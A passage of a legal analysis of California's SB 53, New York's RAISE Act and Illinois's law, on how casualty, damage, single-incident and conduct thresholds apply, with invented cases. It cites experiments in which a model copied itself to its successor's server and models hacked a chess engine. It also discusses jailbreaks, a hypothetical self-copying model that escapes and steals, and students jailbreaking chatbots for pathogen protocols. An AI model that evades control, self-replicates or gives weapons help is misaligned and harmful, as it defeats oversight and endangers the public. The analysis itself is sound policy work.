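| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | Commercial insurance losses | More than $5 million to certify; more than $200 million for payment | One act to certify; one calendar year for payment; mainly the US | Treasury Secretary | Government shares insurers' losses |
| Price-Anderson rules | Deaths, hospital cases, damage | 5 people, or $5 million in total (lower totals in some cases) | 30 days for people; outside the site | NRC | Companies give up certain defences |
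| US disaster declarations | Mainly the cost of public repairs | $1.89 per resident in 2025, as a guide | One disaster; one state | President | Federal aid |
| Seveso III, Annex VI | People, homes, services, property, environment | One death, or €500,000 outside the site, among others | One accident at a covered site | National government | Report to the European Commission |
| China's 2007 regulation | Deaths, serious injuries, direct loss | Top grade: 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or 100 million yuan | Usually 30 days for people; workplaces in China | Government at the level that fits the grade | Investigation and fines |
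| "Catastrophic incident" | Casualties, damage, disruption | None | An affected area | No named official | FEMA must prepare |
| State AI laws | Risk of death, serious injury or property damage | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | One incident; no limit of time or place | Developer first; the attorney general can sue | Duties to plan, publish and report |

Every older law here that uses a number applies it to an event that has happened. The NRC may also count damage that will probably follow, but only once radioactive material has left the site. The AI laws apply the same sort of number to a risk, so a developer has to judge whether a model could contribute to harm on that scale before any harm occurs. The only exception is the duty to report a catastrophic risk that has come about, which applies to an event, as the older laws do.

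A casualty threshold can be applied more precisely after a disaster than before one. A Chinese official can count thirty deaths and correct the count for a month. A developer imagining how somebody might misuse a model cannot tell a plot with 45 victims from one with 55, so the casualty figure can only indicate a rough scale. The EU uses different criteria before and after a chemical accident. Beforehand, the operator of a site must identify the hazards of a major accident, which the directive defines in words, and the operator's duties depend on the quantity of dangerous substances on the site. Deaths and euros matter only for notification afterwards. The threshold of 10^26 computing operations in the AI laws resembles the quantity of chemicals, because both bring a company under the law based on the amount of computation or chemicals involved, without an estimate of victims.

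The AI laws also set their figures much higher. The nuclear rules set their thresholds at five people and five million dollars, while the AI laws require fifty-one people or more than a billion dollars. A factory accident that kills thirty people falls in China's highest grade, but thirty deaths from a toxin made with a model's help may not be reportable in California. Even TRIA's payment trigger, meant for attacks large enough to strain the insurance industry, is a fifth of the damage figure in the AI laws.

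The AI laws also set a higher dollar threshold relative to their casualty threshold, at $20 million per person. The nuclear thresholds of five people and $5 million work out to $1 million per person, or roughly $9 million in today's money, and China's top grade works out to about $500,000 per death. This makes it harder for a disaster that destroys property but spares people to qualify under the AI laws than under the earlier ones.

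A threshold can be lower when the duties it triggers are lighter. Notifying the European Commission requires some paperwork from a government, so a single death is a sensible trigger. By the same reasoning, a bill that could keep a product off the market needs a higher threshold than a law that mostly requires documents. California did the opposite, doubling its damage threshold in the bill that dropped the ban on release. New York was more consistent with this reasoning, lowering its casualty threshold when it dropped its own ban. There is still an argument for a high threshold in a disclosure law. If the threshold were five people, companies would have to write frameworks for accidents that product-safety and negligence law already cover, and plans for the largest dangers might get less attention.

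Finally, Annex VI counts some harms that the AI laws measure only indirectly or not at all. If a model, acting without meaningful human oversight, shut down the water supply of a city of 100,000 people for two days, the loss would be 4.8 million person-hours, 4,800 times the figure in Annex VI. The annex would not apply, because it concerns dangerous substances, but it shows that a legislator can measure disruption without assigning it a monetary value. Under SB 53, the same shutdown would qualify only through the casualties or property losses it caused. SB 53 does not count evacuations in themselves, and it counts a poisoned river only through the people harmed or the value of the property damaged.

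### Did the drafters borrow from these laws?

No known record shows that either of California's figures came from an older disaster law. The relevant committee analyses, hearing transcripts, interviews and sponsors' letter do not give one as a source.

The numbers do little to show whether the AI laws borrowed from the older ones. Fifty appears in two of the older laws, but the nuclear rules use it for people who each suffer $5,000 of damage, and the Chinese regulation uses it for the number of serious injuries at which its "serious" grade begins. None of the older laws contains a figure of one billion dollars. The AI laws do resemble the nuclear and Chinese rules in that either a number of people or a sum of money is enough to meet the threshold. Anyone measuring a disaster might arrive at that form independently, so the likeness is not evidence of borrowing. Unpublished drafts or emails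 could still show that someone in Sacramento had one of these laws in mind.

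## How are people, dollars and incidents counted?

Older disaster laws usually include counting rules, such as the 30-day limits in the American nuclear regulations and China's accident regulation. The frontier AI laws have almost none. Lawyers have to work out from ordinary words which victims count, which losses are property losses and where one incident ends, and the drafters kept changing those words.

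| Text | People | Money | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million "of damage" | One cyberattack or a "series"; no rule for other harms |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 100 | More than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property" | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| Original RAISE Act | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | At least $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property" | No rule |
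| SB 53 as enacted, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | More than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" | "Single incident" |

### Who counts as a victim?

The enacted laws count deaths and serious injuries together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries exceed the casualty threshold. A person who is seriously injured and later dies counts once.

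Journalists and analysts often shorten the phrase in ways that change its meaning. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gives "death or injury of 50 or more people", which would count fifty people with minor injuries. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* keeps the word "serious" but also gives "50 or more" instead of "more than 50". Some coverage also shortened the threshold in a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic shared with members of Congress in 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft borrows California's language and would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. Truthout's headline, *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, omits injuries, while Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026)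 quoted a more accurate version from Politico, "killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people".

Thresholds of "50 or more" and "more than 50" people differ by one person. That difference doesn't matter in a forecast, but after an attack, once hospitals have listed the casualties, it could determine whether a developer has to report.

Thirty deaths and 25 serious injuries would probably meet the threshold even if a defence lawyer argued that the law requires either more than 50 deaths or, separately, more than 50 serious injuries. Almost anyone whom a toxin or an explosion kills has suffered a serious injury first, so there would still be 55 serious injuries.

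None of the texts limits where the victims must be. SB 1047 came closest, because its cyberattack clause protected only infrastructure whose loss would have a debilitating effect in California. The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the model to be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but requires no link between the state and the victims. If a terrorist in Lyon poisons sixty people with the help of a model from San Francisco, all sixty count. The terrorist would also count if he fell seriously ill from the poison, since the definition refers simply to "people".

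The laws also set no time limit for counting casualties. A later death matters less than it does under China's regulation, where it can raise an incident's grade, because the AI laws already count a seriously injured person in full. Delay still matters when injuries appear slowly. Suppose a radiological device seriously injures 45 people at once, and six more develop severe radiation illness a month later. The total passes fifty only in the second month, and the developer's time to report would most naturally start then. California allows 15 days from discovering the incident, and New York allows 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe one occurred.

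Cancer deaths are harder to count. If the same device exposes 200,000 people to a one-in-2,000 chance of fatal cancer, about 100 will die, but perhaps nobody will be able to tell which cancers the device caused. A developer assessing the risk beforehand can reasonably count those 100 deaths, because the definition concerns a foreseeable risk. A regulator who later wants to prove that the harm occurred may never identify 51 people whom the device killed. California's Penal Code presumes that a killing was not criminal if the victim dies more than three years and a day after the act. A court could look to that rule for guidance, but the rule's purpose is to protect defendants against doubtful murder charges, which has little to do with measuring the size of a disaster.

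### What makes an injury serious?

None of these texts defines "serious injury". SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, uses "serious injury" for the threshold, "bodily injury" for stolen weights and loss of control, and "serious physical injury" for the 24-hour warning. Courts usually presume that a legislature means different things by different words, so "serious injury" might include severe psychiatric illness, since it lacks the words "bodily" and "physical". But it appears next to "death" in a definition about weapons, attacks and violent crimes, and most readers would take it to mean physical harm. The differences in wording look more like careless drafting than a deliberate scale.

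A court that wanted a ready-made definition would have several to choose from:

- California's workplace-safety law treats an injury as serious if it requires inpatient hospital care for more than observation or tests, or if it causes an amputation, the loss of an eye or serious permanent disfigurement.
- California's Penal Code includes loss of consciousness, concussion and broken bones in "serious bodily injury".
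- New York's Penal Law requires a substantial risk of death, or lasting disfigurement or impairment, for "serious physical injury".
- New York's Insurance Law uses the exact phrase "serious injury" to limit lawsuits after car crashes. It includes any fracture, and any injury that stops a person's normal activities for 90 of the following 180 days.

These definitions can give very different totals for the same event. Suppose chlorine gas puts 60 people in hospital for two nights, 12 of them come close to death, and all recover fully. All 60 would count under California's workplace rule, which would put the event above the threshold, but only about 12 would count under New York's Penal Law. No court has to adopt either definition, because each belongs to a law with another purpose. California's workplace rule is probably the best fit, since it also exists to make companies report accidents,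 and hospital admissions are easy to count soon after the event.

SB 1047 was vaguer about casualties but clearer about one kind of injury. Its clause on autonomous crimes used "great bodily injury", which California's Penal Code defines as "a significant or substantial physical injury". "Mass casualties" had no such source. Military writers count the wounded as casualties, while many newspaper readers take the word to mean the dead. The nearest American definition may be in a 2013 federal law on FBI assistance, which defines "mass killings" as three or more killings in a single incident. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so no court will interpret the phrase, but a California court would have been unlikely to apply a threshold of three, because the phrase stood beside 500 million dollars of damage and so suggested something much larger.

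New York can settle some of these counting questions without new legislation. The amended RAISE Act lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the law, and the department has already set quarterly deadlines for reports on internal use, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The office could probably define "serious injury" by rule, though it couldn't change the threshold of fifty people. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power, to accept reports made under equivalent federal rules.

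### Which losses count as property?

SB 1047 counted "damage" without limiting it to property, so it could plausibly have covered almost any economic loss. The enacted laws count only property, "tangible or intangible", and omit the "rights in money" that the July version of SB 53 had included.

California's Civil Code treats money and debts as personal property, so if a model empties a bank account, the customer has lost property even though no physical object is missing. A defendant might argue that the legislature meant to stop counting money when it deleted the word "money" from the definition. That reading fits poorly with the rest of the definition, which covers theft and extortion, crimes that mostly involve taking money.

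Ransom should count by the same reasoning. A company that pays 20 million dollars to unlock its computers has lost that money. The company's agreement to pay doesn't rule this out, because the Penal Code describes extortion partly as obtaining property with the victim's consent.

Repair costs should usually count as well. Courts commonly measure damage to an object by the cost of repair or the fall in its value, whichever is less. A power company that spends 80 million dollars replacing burnt-out transformers can claim that amount, but not a further 30 million dollars for better ones. Because SB 53 defines property to include intangible things, the cost of restoring deleted files should count too. This avoids the disputes insurers have often raised over such claims under policies limited to physical damage.

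Lost business is the most doubtful item, and it can be many times larger than the cost of repairs. Suppose an attack closes a car factory for a month without damaging any machines, and the company loses $300 million in profit. A company doesn't normally own profit it has not yet earned. The Attorney General could reply that the company has less money than it would have had, and that money is property. But then every expense, including overtime and lawyers' fees, would be a loss of property, and the word "property" would exclude almost nothing. The state has a better argument under California's Business and Professions Code, which also contains SB 53. The code makes the goodwill of a business property and describes goodwill as the expectation of continued public patronage. A company whose customers leave for good after an attack has arguably lost some goodwill, but one that only sells its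 cars a month late has not.

Stolen data is also hard to count, because the owner of a copied file still has it and loses only exclusive control, which can be worth a great deal. In 1984 the US Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in a case about pesticide data, so the theft of a secret drug formula probably qualifies, although experts might disagree by hundreds of millions of dollars about its value. The case for counting personal records is weaker, because courts hearing lawsuits over data breaches have often doubted that people own their names and addresses in a way that gives them a market value. The definition doesn't limit property to what outsiders own, so a developer might have to count the value of its own model's weights if they leaked.

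The enacted laws exclude one kind of loss, "the loss of value of equity", so a stock market panic cannot push a smaller accident over the dollar threshold. If an attack causes $200 million of damage to a company worth $40 billion, and its share price then falls by a tenth, the shareholders lose $4 billion, but only the $200 million counts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this exclusion among the changes that addressed the opposition's concerns.

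The exclusion covers only the value of shares, so if a model breaks into brokerage accounts and transfers 1.2 billion dollars of stock to a thief, the owners have still lost property in the ordinary sense. The exclusion is also evidence that the drafters took "property" broadly, because a definition limited to things that are broken or stolen would not need to exclude falling share prices. Courts must construe SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which also helps the Attorney General. The whistleblower chapter in the Labor Code repeats the exclusion but does not define property.

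### Where does one incident end?

The final version of SB 53, which New York and Illinois copied, requires a "single incident" and drops the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July version. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had no general single-incident requirement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, required only that the harm come from the developer's use, storage or release of a model through one of the listed kinds of conduct.

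The final wording of SB 53 leaves some doubt about whether the single-incident rule applies to casualties as well as damage. The definition gives the casualty figure, then the damage figure, then the words "arising from a single incident", with no comma before them. American courts sometimes apply a phrase in that position only to the nearest item. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), for example, the Supreme Court decided that "involving a minor or ward", at the end of a list of three offences, described only the last. If a court read SB 53 the same way, the rule would apply only to the billion dollars in damage, and twenty separate poisoners who each killed three people with a model's help would together exceed the casualty figure.

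Summaries of the law differ on whether the single-incident requirement applies to the people as well as the money. The Center for AI Safety puts a comma between the two, which ties the requirement only to the money. Goodwin also has a comma there but adds another just before "in a single incident", which suggests that the phrase covers both. The forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* also appears to apply the requirement to both.

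"Single incident" is much more plausibly read as applying to both the casualty and dollar figures. The definition follows it with "involving a frontier model doing any of the following", which introduces the list of covered conduct. If the whole phrase applied only to the money, deaths would not have to involve a weapon, a crime or a loss of control. Fifty-one suicides over several years, each after long conversations with a chatbot, could then amount to a catastrophic risk. Wiener told the Assembly that a single suicide of this kind might not fit his bill's definitions, and it is hard to believe he meant other deaths to count regardless of the list.

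The laws do not define an incident, and similar words have been litigated in insurance cases. Property insurers often promise a maximum payment for each "occurrence". After the destruction of the World Trade Center, with billions of dollars at stake, juries in 2004 decided that the two planes were one occurrence under some insurers' policies and two under others', depending on the wording. One policy form counted losses from a series of similar causes together. The words "scheme, or course of conduct" would have had a similar effect in SB 53, but the drafters removed them, and a court that knows this will hesitate to read them back in.

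A single incident can have many victims. If a model releases one piece of self-spreading malicious code that disables 3,000 companies overnight, most people would call that one attack. Deciding whether to count one incident or several gets harder as the attacks become more separate in time, method or target.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a terrorist uses a model's expert help to release a toxin that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25. The total is 55, which exceeds the casualty figure in all three states. The July version of SB 53 and the original RAISE Act would not have covered this harm. If doctors or a court decide that five of the 25 injuries were not serious, the total drops to exactly 50 and no longer exceeds the figure.

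Suppose that a model acting without human oversight attacks the control system of a refinery. The explosion seriously injures 45 people and causes 950 million dollars of damage to the plant and nearby homes. This misses the casualty figure by six people and the damage figure by a little over 50 million dollars, and the laws have no way of combining the two. If the fractions could be added, the harm would qualify, with 90 percent of one figure and 95 percent of the other making 185 percent. SB 1047 would have covered the same explosion because its damage figure was 500 million dollars.

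The dispute about what counts as a loss of property could change this result. Suppose the 45 people need 60 million dollars of medical care. If all money people have to spend is a loss of property, the damage comes to 1.01 billion dollars and exceeds the threshold. If only the plant and the homes count, it stays at 950 million. A court would probably leave out the medical bills, since they result from injuries to people, whom the definition already counts separately.

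In the last case, copies of one model commit 10,000 thefts of 200,000 dollars each, without human oversight, for a total of two billion dollars. The thefts meet the threshold only if at least 5,001 of them count as one incident, because 5,000 add up to exactly one billion dollars and the total must exceed that.

| Text | 30 dead, 25 seriously injured | 45 seriously injured, $950 million | 10,000 thefts of $200,000 |
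|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably, as "mass casualties" | Yes | Probably |
| SB 53, July 2025 | No | No | Yes, if they form one scheme or course of conduct |
| Original RAISE Act | No | No | Probably |
| Enacted laws | Yes | No, unless medical bills count | Depends on the facts |

Under the enacted laws, whether the thefts count as one incident should depend on how the copies came to be stealing. If 10,000 criminals each set up a copy, they have committed 10,000 separate crimes, and the drafters deliberately removed the words that might have combined them. If one model escaped its developer's control, copied itself and began to steal, the state has a good argument that the escape was the single incident and every theft arose from it, since evading control is covered conduct. The developer could answer that each theft required new decisions by a separate copy and had a different victim,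 and that the thefts took place over weeks or months. The state's argument seems stronger if the thefts happened quickly and by the same method, but no court has ruled on it.

A wrong guess could leave the thefts unreported. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, which this one would not. Unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the act describes, the duty to report would depend on whether the thefts were a single incident. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version in which a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property" was reportable at any size. Under that wording, the developer would have had to report the escape after the first theft.

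## What must the AI model have done for the harm to count?

Under California's SB 53, an attack that kills sixty people with a frontier model's help counts only if the harm arises from listed conduct by the model, the developer's own activity contributes materially to it, and no exclusion applies. The drafters narrowed the list of conduct between July and September 2025, with changes that included removing help with hacking. The law firm Akerman calls the list, which Illinois shares with California, "unlikely to be controversial".

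### Expert-level help with a weapon

A model can meet this part of the list just by giving advice, if the advice amounts to "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This holds even if humans plan and carry out the whole attack. Help with the release is enough, even if the attackers stole the weapon.

SB 53 does not define "expert-level" assistance. The phrase most naturally describes the quality of the help, so an explanation simple enough for a beginner would qualify if it contained what a specialist would have told them. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck 2026) calls the requirement "a relatively high standard". SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act did not require expert-level help. They covered any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon whose creation or use a model had caused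 or materially enabled, provided the harm was large enough. A model that managed a terrorist group's money and found it a supplier could have given material help without giving expert help with weapons. Goodwin's summary of SB 53 omits the expert-level requirement and mentions only a model "aiding" in the creation or release of a weapon.

### Crimes without a human in charge

The list also covers a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Theft includes getting property through lies (theft by false pretense), which is probably why Davis Wright Tremaine lists "fraud" among the crimes in the Illinois act.

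Earlier texts covered more crimes. SB 1047 included any crime in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony". California classes arson as a serious felony, so the July draft would have covered a model that deliberately started a fire and burned down $1.5 billion worth of empty homes. The final text would not, unless the model had also carried out a cyberattack or escaped control. The final text also omits manslaughter. If a model running a hospital's drug pumps killed sixty patients through what would be gross negligence in a nurse, SB 1047 would probably have covered the deaths, but the final SB 53 would cover them only if they amounted to murder or assault.

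Murder and theft also depend on what the offender intended, and lawyers have no settled way to decide what a model intends. SB 53 avoids part of the problem by asking what the conduct would be "if the conduct had been committed by a human". A court could answer by looking at the pattern of behaviour, as it does with people. A model that opens accounts under false names and moves customers' money into them has done something that would be theft if a person did it, but a model that sends payments to the wrong accounts because of a bug has not, since a clerk who did the same through carelessness would not be committing theft.

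The condition on human oversight also became harder to meet. SB 1047 required only that human oversight be "limited", and the July draft required only "limited human intervention", while the final text requires that there be no meaningful human oversight. If a bank employee glances once a day at a log of a model's 40,000 transactions, oversight is limited, but expert witnesses would have to address whether it is meaningful. The word "meaningful" does at least stop a developer from relying on an employee who approves everything without reading it.

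SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in one respect, since it covers a cyberattack on any target, not only on critical infrastructure. SB 53 does not define "cyberattack".

### Evading control

If a model evades the control of its developer or user, the harm can count even if no weapon or crime was involved and humans were watching. For example, the harm would count if a model wrecked a power plant while ignoring its operators' commands to stop.

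The September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives some idea of what legislators had in mind. It describes two experiments, neither of which hurt anyone. In one, a model due for replacement copied its own code to the computer meant for its successor. In the other, models losing at chess sometimes hacked the opposing program.

The Chamber of Progress complained that, without technical criteria for evasion, companies could face investigation over "assumptions about what a model might enable", according to a letter excerpted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the September 2 print. The objection is partly right, because SB 53 has no test for telling evasion from an ordinary malfunction. An agent that keeps deleting files after a user tells it to stop might be evading control or might have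 failed to process the message. But evasion matters to the definition only when it could lead to harm above one of the casualty or dollar thresholds, so a developer does not have to treat every model that fails to follow instructions as a catastrophic risk.

This part of the list does not cover every loss of control by a developer. If thieves copy a model's weights and the model then does what they ask, the thieves, not the model, have evaded the developer's control. A "jailbreak", in which a user words a request so that the model breaks its developer's rules, is less clear. The state could argue that the model evaded the developer's control. But if every jailbreak counted, most misuse would too. The condition on human oversight of cyberattacks would then have almost no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make other parts of a statute pointless.

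### A gang that uses a model as its tool

A criminal gang could use a frontier model to attack California's ports and payment networks, causing $5 billion in damage but no deaths or injuries. That is five times SB 53's damage threshold, but whether the law covers the harm would depend on how the gang used the model.

If the gang asked the model to find weaknesses and write malicious code, then launched the code itself, the model assisted in a cyberattack but did not engage in one. If the model carried out the attack while gang members chose the targets and approved each step, it acted under human supervision. SB 53 does not require the supervisors to be honest or to work for the developer. The Attorney General could argue that oversight is meaningful only if it might prevent harm. That reading suits the law's purpose but fits its wording poorly, because people who steer an attack are clearly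 intervening in it. If the gang gave one instruction and then stopped monitoring the model, the state has a much stronger case that nobody oversaw what followed.

The July draft covered all three versions because it listed a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" and set no condition about human oversight. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) by Representative Jay Obernolte of California, would restore some of that coverage. It keeps the two figures but adds a "cyber weapon" to the weapons a model may not help with. The bill does not define the term, but code written to cripple a port seems a likely example.

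| Text | Gang launches code that the model wrote | Model attacks while gang approves each step | Model attacks after one instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, if the code counts as "precise instructions" | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original RAISE Act | Probably not | No | Possibly |
| Enacted state laws | No | Probably not | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, if the code is a "cyber weapon" and the help is not publicly available | Same as for launched code | Probably |

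If the enacted laws do not cover the attack, the developer does not have to address it in its framework or report it. The gang's members would still face prosecution, and victims could try to sue the developer for negligence.

The committee's September analysis does not explain why "assist" was deleted. It lists "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the changes made to meet the opposition's concerns, without naming this one. The same analysis warned that state-sponsored groups could use AI to launch large attacks on power grids, yet humans would lead most such attacks, and the final text leaves those out. SB 53's opening findings also mention "malicious uses" and "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". The Attorney General could cite those findings in a close case, but courts seldom let a preamble override the operative words, and the deletion of "assist" counts against the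 state.

There is a reasonable case for the narrower wording. Programmers use models constantly, and the same skill finds flaws for attackers and for companies that want to fix them. A law that counted every kind of assistance might seem to cover a model that tidied up an innocent-looking script. But the definition already addresses most of that worry by requiring that the harm exceed a billion dollars and that the developer contributed materially to it. The drafters could also have required "expert-level" help, as they did for weapons. The definition now covers a model that coaches a human poisoner but not one that coaches a human hacker, and no public document explains the difference.

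### How large must the contribution be?

SB 1047 applied to harm that a model "caused or materially enabled". To enable something usually means to make it possible, so a defendant could argue that the model did not enable an attacker who would have succeeded anyway. SB 53 requires only that the developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the harm. If a model cuts a skilled attacker's preparation from a year to three months, it may have contributed materially to an attack he could eventually have carried out alone. None of the texts defines its test, so the difference may be smaller in court than the wording suggests.

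The original RAISE Act used the same words as SB 1047 but added a rule for harm inflicted by a human who came between the developer and the victims. Under the New York State Senate's text, the developer's activities counted as a cause of such harm only if:

- they were a "substantial factor" in bringing it about;
- the human's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them;
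- a different design, better security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The requirement of a probable consequence would have caused the most trouble. If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in 50 million would try to use it for a mass poisoning, its developer should expect two attempts, even though any particular user is extremely unlikely to make one. A court might therefore call an attempt probable if it considered all the users together, but not if it considered only the actual poisoner. The gang that gave its model one instruction would have raised the same problem in New York.

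Gluck notes that the enacted laws dropped both "substantial factor" and "probable consequence", and describes the remaining standard as broad. Dropping "substantial factor" probably matters least, because California's standard jury instructions already describe it as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. That is close to a material contribution. Dropping the condition about prevention matters more, because under SB 53 a risk counts even if no reasonable safeguard could remove it.

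The original RAISE Act could stop a company from releasing a product, so it was fair to ask whether the company could have prevented the harm. That question matters less now that the laws mainly require companies to assess and describe their risks, and the public would especially want to know about a danger that nobody knows how to prevent. New York's amended act still lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible for a particular harm, but this has little effect on penalties under the act because they do not punish the harm itself.

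### What the exclusions remove

The most important exclusion is for information that is already public "in a substantially similar form." The July draft did not have it, and the committee listed it among the changes that addressed the opposition's concerns.

SB 1047's version of the exception applied only if an "ordinary person" could reasonably get the information. SB 53 drops that condition, so an article in a specialist journal may be enough even if few readers could find or understand it. But SB 1047 let a developer cite a smaller AI model as the alternative source. SB 53 does not accept any foundation model, so a company cannot excuse its chatbot by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

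The argument for excluding publicly available information is that a model repeating a textbook adds little to the danger. The law does not treat the publisher or the library as a source of catastrophic risk, and a developer that had to block everything in a university chemistry course would make its product much less useful to students. The exclusion also focuses the law on what a model adds beyond existing sources, which the developer can control.

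Critics can reply that amateurs often fail for reasons other than a lack of facts. They may not know which papers to trust or what they did wrong. A model can choose among the papers, explain the jargon and answer follow-up questions. The committee's analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training got past chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, had identified four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, along with detailed protocols. Much of that material may have been public already, but the students did not have to assemble it themselves.

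The critics' point is strong, but the wording of SB 53 partly addresses it. A protocol that a model writes for one person's equipment is not obviously in "substantially similar form" to published journal articles. The exclusion also refers to "information", so the state can argue that diagnosing a failed experiment is a different kind of assistance. The exclusion is harder to defend when dangerous information becomes public later. If a scientist posts a complete protocol for a weapon online, a model's ability to recite it no longer counts as a catastrophic risk, even though more people can now find the protocol and want help with it.

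The FRONTIER Act's weapons clause drops "expert-level" and instead requires the model to have provided "assistance that is not publicly available". It keeps the exclusion for information. The new wording would cover simple help that nobody else offers, but it could also lead to disputes over whether assistance is publicly available if anyone can hire a consultant who provides it.

The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government would cover a national laboratory that used a frontier model to design nuclear warheads. The model would be giving expert-level help with a nuclear weapon, so without the exclusion its developer might have to treat that work as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments, so the same work for the British government would not be exempt.

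The exclusion for harm from a model combined with other software adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution, but it does make clear that the model's own part matters. For example, the developer can rely on the exclusion if a criminal's program attacks a bank and uses the model only to translate its menus, but not if the model chooses which accounts the program empties.

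### One biological attack, condition by condition

In a hypothetical case, a man with no laboratory training spends five months asking a frontier model how to grow a dangerous pathogen. His attempts fail until the model diagnoses the problem. He releases the pathogen in an airport, where 15 people catch it and pass it on to 60 others. Of these 75 people, 22 die, 41 become seriously ill and 12 have mild symptoms.

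| Condition | In this case | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Training took 3 × 10^26 operations | Training took less than 10^26 |
| Developer's activity | The developer sold access to the model | Another company developed and ran the model |
| Foreseeable and material risk | The developer's tests had shown that the model could coach beginners | No careful developer could have anticipated it |
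| Material contribution | The man failed until the model helped | A trained microbiologist used the model only to tidy his notes |
| Casualty figure | 63 dead or seriously ill | 13 of the 63 had only mild illness, which leaves exactly 50 |
| Single incident | All the infections came from one release | Two unrelated releases each harmed about 30 people |
| Listed conduct | The model solved a problem that would normally need a specialist | The model explained only school biology |
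| Public information | No public source explained his particular failure | A manual gave the same solution in much the same words |
| Federal activity | The man acted alone | The harm came from lawful federal research |
| Other software | The advice came from the model | A separate program gave the advice |

A developer contesting the case would probably argue that the information was already public. Its lawyers could find a published source for nearly every sentence in five months of conversations. The Attorney General's best answer would be the exchange in which the model diagnosed the failed attempts, since that advice depended on what the man had told it and had not been published. If the developer had deleted the conversations, both sides would have to guess what the model had said.

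The foreseeability requirement could give a developer an argument for not reporting an attack. SB 53 requires developers to report harm that results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one. If nobody had expected the model to be able to coach beginners, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had existed, and so there was nothing to report. That reading would excuse companies from reporting the incidents regulators most need to learn about. A court that followed the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally would have good reason to reject it, perhaps by finding that misuse of this general kind was foreseeable even if the details were not.

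## Would an AI-enabled cyberattack cause a billion dollars of damage?

Cyberattacks have cost more than a billion dollars several times without AI, at least when the total includes lost business. The damage figure in the state laws is harder to exceed, because it counts only damage to or loss of property from a single incident, and much of the loss in the best-known estimates is not clearly loss of property. An attack that uses AI could still exceed it. The chance depends more on whether one attack disables something that thousands of organisations rely on than on how many attacks AI makes possible.

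### How often losses have passed a billion dollars

*Rewriting History* (2026), by Tom Johansmeyer of the University of Kent, has the fullest public list of cyber events that each hit many victims. It gathers 93 published cost estimates for 24 such events since 1998. Twenty-two of the events cost at least $1 billion in 2025 dollars. Thirteen of those happened between 1998 and 2004, three in 2007 and 2008, and six since 2017.

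Four worms from 2000 to 2004 (ILOVEYOU, Klez, SoBig and MyDoom) account for about three-fifths of all the losses on the list. Worms are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Nothing since has come close to the $73 billion that Johansmeyer gives for SoBig.

The oldest figures are the weakest. Several of the largest come from mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "Several Billion", and Johansmeyer picked $1 billion, a choice he says could fairly be called guesswork. He thinks his sources are more likely to exaggerate than to understate, but he also leaves out large losses that fell on a single victim.

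Most big attacks cost far less than a billion dollars. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* covers the 100 largest cyber incidents from roughly the five years before 2020. Their reported losses totaled $18 billion, an average of $180 million each.

### Four attacks and an outage

NotPetya was malicious software that spread from a small Ukrainian software company in 2017 and paralysed businesses around the world. The White House blamed the Russian military (Sobczak, 2018, *White House pins 'reckless' cyberattack on Russia*) and estimated the damage at $10 billion. A Wired list on Zinio gives the losses of six large victims, which range from $129 million at the consumer-goods company Reckitt Benckiser to $870 million at the drug company Merck and total about $2.3 billion. The Irregular Warfare Initiative tried to trace the White House's total to particular victims and accounted for nearly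 half of it. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion, which Johansmeyer rejects as an outlier at both ends. All of these totals exceed $1 billion.

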